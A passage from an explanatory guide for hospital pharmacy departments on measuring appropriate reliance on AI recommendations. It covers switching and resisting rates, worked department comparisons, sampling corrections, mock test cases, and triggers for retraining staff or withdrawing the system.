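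Five of the 12 recommendations are wrong, far more than a good system would produce. The facilitator needs to tell pharmacists this and give the error rate from the hospital's own test. Otherwise the session could make them too suspicious, particularly since Kim and colleagues found that an error reduces trust more than a success increases it.

To learn whether the session works, the department can train a random half of its pharmacists, then test everyone on new cases before training the rest.

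### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Assessing the results of a training session or of ordinary work requires two measures, both based on cases in which the pharmacist's first answer differs from the system's.

switching to right advice = mistaken pharmacist switches to the right advice ÷ all cases where she was wrong and the advice was right

resisting wrong advice = correct pharmacist keeps her answer ÷ all cases where she was right and the advice was wrong

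A low rate of switching to right advice means under-reliance, and a low rate of resisting wrong advice means over-reliance. Both rates are needed because a pharmacist who accepts everything scores 100% on switching and 0% on resisting, and one who refuses everything scores the reverse. In the dermatology experiment with cited sources, physicians switched to right advice in 110 of 171 cases (64%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (65%).

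Hayden and colleagues found that 65 students improved with the chatbot and 26 got worse. These counts show that it helped more students than it harmed, but they don't measure reliance, because they leave out how many students were wrong at first and could have improved, and how many were right at first and could have got worse.

### Two departments

Suppose two departments each handle 1,000 cases with the same AI system. In each department, the pharmacists' first answers are right in 850 cases and the AI is right in 900. The pharmacists and the AI disagree in 150 cases, of which the AI is right in 100 and the pharmacists in 50. They agree in the other 850 cases, where both are right in 800 and both are wrong in 50.

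| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 90 of 100 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Resists wrong advice | 10 of 50 (20%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Accepts the advice when they disagree | 130 of 150 (87%) | 75 of 150 (50%) |
| Right in the end | 800 + 90 + 10 = 900 | 800 + 70 + 45 = 915 |

Department B gets more cases right, although it accepts much less advice. Department A does no better than the AI would alone, so its pharmacists' review adds nothing to accuracy. A manager who looked only at acceptance would wrongly conclude that A was doing better. If the software counted every case in which the final decision matched the advice, the departments would look almost alike, with A scoring 98% and B 92.5%.

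Neither department could get more than 950 right by choosing between the two answers, because in 50 cases both answers are wrong.

A makes 20 more correct decisions than B per 100 disagreements in which the AI is right, and 70 fewer per 100 in which it is wrong. B therefore does better here, where the AI is right in 67% of disagreements, but A would do better with a system that was right in more than about 78% (70 ÷ 90). As a system improves, pharmacists should become more willing to switch to its recommendations, so a department that sets a fixed target for refusals could harm patients.

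Which pattern is safer also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. B rejects correct advice 20 more times than A but accepts wrong advice 35 fewer times. A's pattern would be safer only if rejecting correct advice did, on average, more than 1.75 times as much harm as accepting wrong advice (35 ÷ 20). That could happen if the AI's correct advice mostly prevented serious overdoses while its wrong advice mostly caused small delays.

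### Collecting the data when the right answer is uncertain

Most pharmacy software records whether the pharmacist accepted the advice. These measures also require her first answer, given before she sees the advice, and asking for it on every order would take too long. The department can ask for it on a random sample, perhaps one order in 20, and on all high-risk orders where pharmacists already decide first. It should also watch for first answers that pharmacists type in two seconds just to reveal the recommendation.

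Finding out who was right is harder. A second person can check a filled bottle by identifying the tablets, and a later blood level can often settle a disagreement over a vancomycin dose. Suppose the system recommended 1,600 mg a day, the pharmacist gave 1,000 mg, and the patient's measured AUC was 450. If clearance stayed the same, AUC rises in proportion to the dose, so 1,600 mg would have given an AUC of 720, above the target range of 400 to 600. The pharmacist was therefore right to refuse. If the system had recommended 1,250 mg, the AUC would have been about 563. Both doses would have been acceptable, and the case would count towards neither measure.

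This calculation fails when a patient's kidney function is changing, and many decisions have no later test. For those decisions, two experts can judge both answers without being told which is which, as in the local validation.

The experts should review accepted advice as well as refusals. If Department A reviewed only its 20 refusals, it would find that half were mistaken and might tell its pharmacists to accept more advice. It would miss the 40 cases where they had accepted wrong advice.

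Reviewing every acceptance may take too long, but the experts can review a sample if the department scales up the results correctly. Suppose they review all 20 refusals and one in five of the 130 acceptances. They would expect to find about 18 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones among the 26 sampled acceptances.

| | Counting only reviewed cases | Multiplying sampled acceptances by five | True figure |
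|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 18 of 28 (64%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90% |
| Resists wrong advice | 10 of 18 (56%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20% |

Without the correction, a department that accepts most wrong advice appears to resist more than half of it. The experts should also review some cases in which the pharmacist and the system agreed from the start, because those cases will contain any errors they share.

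A very accurate system makes too few errors in live work for a department to measure how often pharmacists resist them. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the pharmacists' own answers are right in eight of those cases, the department can measure resistance in only eight cases. Even if pharmacists resisted all eight errors, their true rate of resistance could be as low as about 69%.

Mock cases with known answers can help measure how much pharmacists rely on AI. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* used such cases, and a department can build its own from past orders in a test version of its software. It should never plant wrong advice in a live order, because the pharmacist might follow it. People probably check more carefully when they know they are being tested, so the results will tend to overstate how well they catch the AI's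 errors at work. Each pharmacist will also see only a few wrong recommendations, which is enough for a useful conversation with them but not for ranking or disciplining anyone.

### When to retrain staff or withdraw the system

A department should agree before launch on which problems would trigger a response, while it can consider withdrawing the tool without having to defend the purchase. The response depends on whether the fault lies in the AI's advice or in how pharmacists use it.

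| What the data show | Response |
|---|---|
| Pharmacists accept more wrong advice, but the system's accuracy is unchanged | Practise on the errors they missed, and check whether a new screen or a heavier workload explains the change |
| Pharmacists refuse more right advice | Ask for their reasons, then practise on cases where the surprising answer was right |
| Accuracy falls in one group, such as patients over 85 | Stop using the system for that group and tell staff the same day |
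| A serious error has a cause that could affect other patients, such as a wrong unit | Suspend the system, and look for patients who have already received a wrong dose |
| Final decisions are less accurate than pharmacists working alone | Withdraw the system |
| Resistance stays low after retraining | Change the review procedure, or withdraw the system if that fails |

The department should act on a serious error without waiting for a trend. The other measures vary by chance, so the department needs a limit that allows for this. Suppose pharmacists normally resist 90% of wrong advice and the department tests them on 50 such cases each month. A reasonable limit would be 40, because a result that low or lower would occur by chance in only about 2.5% of months. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would still be about one in four, so after a low result the department should repeat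 the test with new cases before it retrains everyone.

To judge whether pharmacists would do better without the system, a department needs current data on how well they work alone. The answers they give before seeing the system's advice provide an estimate, but pharmacists may put less effort into these answers once they know that advice will follow. Some mock cases should therefore include no advice. These cases also maintain the skill pharmacists need to review the system's recommendations. Patel writes in Drug Topics that "verification without foundational knowledge is just rubber-stamping." The same cases keep pharmacists in practice for when the department has to switch the system off.
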